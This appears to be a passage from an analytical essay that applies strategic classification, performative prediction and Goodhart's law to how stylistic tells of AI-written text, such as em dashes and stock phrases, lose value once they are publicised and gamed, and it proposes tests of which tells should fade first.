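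Readers judge whether a person wrote a text, and anyone who wants it to pass as human tries to remove the signs of AI writing. An AI laboratory can do this for all its users at once. Some signs are easier to remove than others. Replacing a dash with a comma takes a second, but if all the experts quoted in an article sound alike, fixing it means interviewing real experts, which may take days.

When gaming is a matter of degree, Jury can sometimes allow for it by raising the threshold. Suppose the school wants to admit families that originally owned more than 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.05 on the game's scale. Parents will buy up to 39 books to get in, so the school should require 140. It then admits exactly the right families, but a family that started with 101 books has to buy 39 it doesn't need. Human writers are in the same position if readers respond to cleaned-up AI text by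 demanding ever clearer signs that a person wrote what they're reading.

The bar also works badly if it is harder for some people to reach than for others, a case that *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) examines. If a book costs one group 0.1 instead of 0.05, a family in that group with 110 books would have to spend 3 to reach 140, so it will give up, even though the school wanted that family. Similarly, someone who learned English mainly from formal writing may find it harder than a native speaker to sound casual.

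Unlike Jury, readers of AI writing have no single published rule, so people guess at the rules from news stories, accusations and detector scores. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a version in which Contestant has to infer a hidden rule from examples, such as which friends got a loan. It defines the "price of opacity" as Jury's error rate when the rule is hidden minus its error rate when it is published.

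Keeping a rule secret can make the judge less accurate. People who are slightly wrong about the rule make the wrong changes, and some who would have qualified under an open rule are rejected. In experiments with loan data, secrecy could do the most harm to people with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from. A university that hides its criteria for suspecting AI use may therefore hurt honest students who guess those criteria wrong, especially students who know few others to ask.

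*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as a case of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes what it is about. A rule is stable in this sense if it is still the best rule for the data that result from using it. "A dash means AI" is not stable, because laboratories and users can remove dashes. "A dash means a person" would not be stable either, because if many readers came to believe it, anyone could ask Claude to add one. When a feature is easy to add or remove, the ratio should drift towards one, at which point the feature is not evidence either way, so the figure of 63 to 1 is useful only while few people act on it.

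### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart made a related observation about monetary policy in 1975, writing that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) gives a more exact definition, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy used for it.

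The paper distinguishes four kinds, and the em dash can illustrate two of them. In the adversarial kind, someone with different aims causes the collapse, such as a student who removes the dashes from a chatbot's essay. In the extremal kind, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Using fewer dashes made a model's punctuation more like people's as the rate fell from GPT-5's seven per 1,000 words to the human 2.9, but any further drop made it less like theirs.

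*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which optimising a measure too much is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. There is no evidence that Anthropic used a low dash count as its measure of human-like punctuation, but if it had, the change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would be an example of harm.

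### Three predictions

Publicised tells should lose their value first, because nobody can deliberately remove a habit they don't know about. Geng and Trotta found that in arXiv abstracts, "delve" declined after it became notorious, while "significant" kept rising. Druck reports that the average strength of 11 well-known tells fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model family, while thousands of other tells remained.

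The web as a whole fits this pattern less well. Between late 2025 and early 2026, Pew Research Center's count of typical AI vocabulary fell from 28.2 to 26.0 per 10,000 words, and phrases like "not X but Y" fell from 2.7 to 2.4. But em dashes, the most famous tell, rose from 8.6 to 11.2. Text from older models may explain that rise, though it should also have kept the vocabulary count high.

A new test began on 2 October 2026, when Dellinger (2026) told Gizmodo's readers in *‘This Matters’* that "this matters" was now the biggest single tell. If the phrase disappears from the next Claude, that alone will prove little, because by Druck's figures somewhat more than a third of the tells in GPT-5.6 Sol were gone from Astra, and hardly any of those that went can have been famous. A stronger test would compare many publicised phrases with equally overused ones that the press never mentioned. If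 both groups disappear at the same rate over several versions, the prediction that publicised phrases disappear faster is wrong.

Unnamed tells should last longer as a group than named ones, even if many individual ones vanish when a laboratory trains its next model. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) gives some support for this. Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Google's Argon could identify almost perfectly which of the three biggest laboratories' models had written a text, so Claude's writing was still recognizable after its dashes had nearly disappeared. But the models' explanations for their answers echoed known traits of AI writing, so they may have relied partly on tells that already have names.

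A better test would be to train one classifier only on well-known tells and another only on the remaining features, then run both on each new model version without retraining them. If the second lost accuracy as quickly as the first, that would mean publicity does not make tells unreliable sooner.

Easy changes should come before hard ones, since Contestant always takes the easiest way to be accepted. The dash can't be used to separate the effect of ease from that of fame, because it is both the most famous tell and one of the easiest to remove. Semicolons are just as easy to replace and few readers suspect them, yet Opus 5.5 used 73% fewer of them than Opus 5 in Arena's chat answers. "Not X but Y" is famous, but removing it usually means rebuilding the sentence, and Astra still uses corrective phrases far more often than people do. Ease seems to have mattered more than fame in these two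 cases, though they come from different companies' models.

Structure should be harder to change than wording. *SlopShape* (2026), which identifies AI-written commercial web posts by their structure, found that detection still worked after the posts were reworded. This prediction would look less likely if new models lost their usual article structure but kept their stock phrases, or if people disguising AI text added real interviews before they changed any words.

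Researchers would have to measure how hard a feature is to remove before writers and models drop it, because otherwise they could call any change easy afterward. For writers, they could time how long it takes to remove the feature without changing the meaning. For models, they could train the feature away and record how much the writing gets worse, as Paech and colleagues did with their lists of banned phrases.
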